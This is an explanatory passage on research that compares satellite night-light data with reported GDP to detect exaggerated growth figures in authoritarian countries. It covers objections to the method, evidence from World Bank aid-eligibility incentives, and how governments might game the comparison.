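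The main objection is that light and output may be related differently in authoritarian countries. A country that grows by expanding its mines may produce much more without becoming much brighter, and its accurate growth figures would then look exaggerated. The pattern remained after Martinez adjusted for differences in economic structure, urbanisation, access to electricity and the capacity of statistical offices, though a difference that nobody measured could still explain it.

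His evidence about incentives is harder to explain this way. Poor countries can receive cheap loans and grants from the World Bank's International Development Association, but lose them if they become too rich, so they have a reason not to exaggerate their growth. The pattern appeared only after countries became ineligible for this aid. It was also concentrated in the parts of GDP that rely on the government's own information and are hard for outsiders to verify. A difference in how people use electric light wouldn't obviously produce either result.

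The satellites' sensors couldn't register further increases in brightness in the centres of large cities. If authoritarian countries did more of their building in places that were already very bright, the records would understate their growth in light and make their GDP figures look exaggerated. The method also treats the freest countries as the standard, so it can't detect an exaggeration that all countries share.

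A government can't edit the satellites' records, but it could install more street lights or leave them on longer. Few governments had a reason to do this when nobody compared light with their growth figures. They would have one if lenders began to rely on the comparison, though the extra light would cost money every night. Lenders would also risk penalising honest governments whose economies grew without much extra light. An unusual gap between light and reported growth is therefore better used to decide which countries' accounts to examine than to prove falsification.
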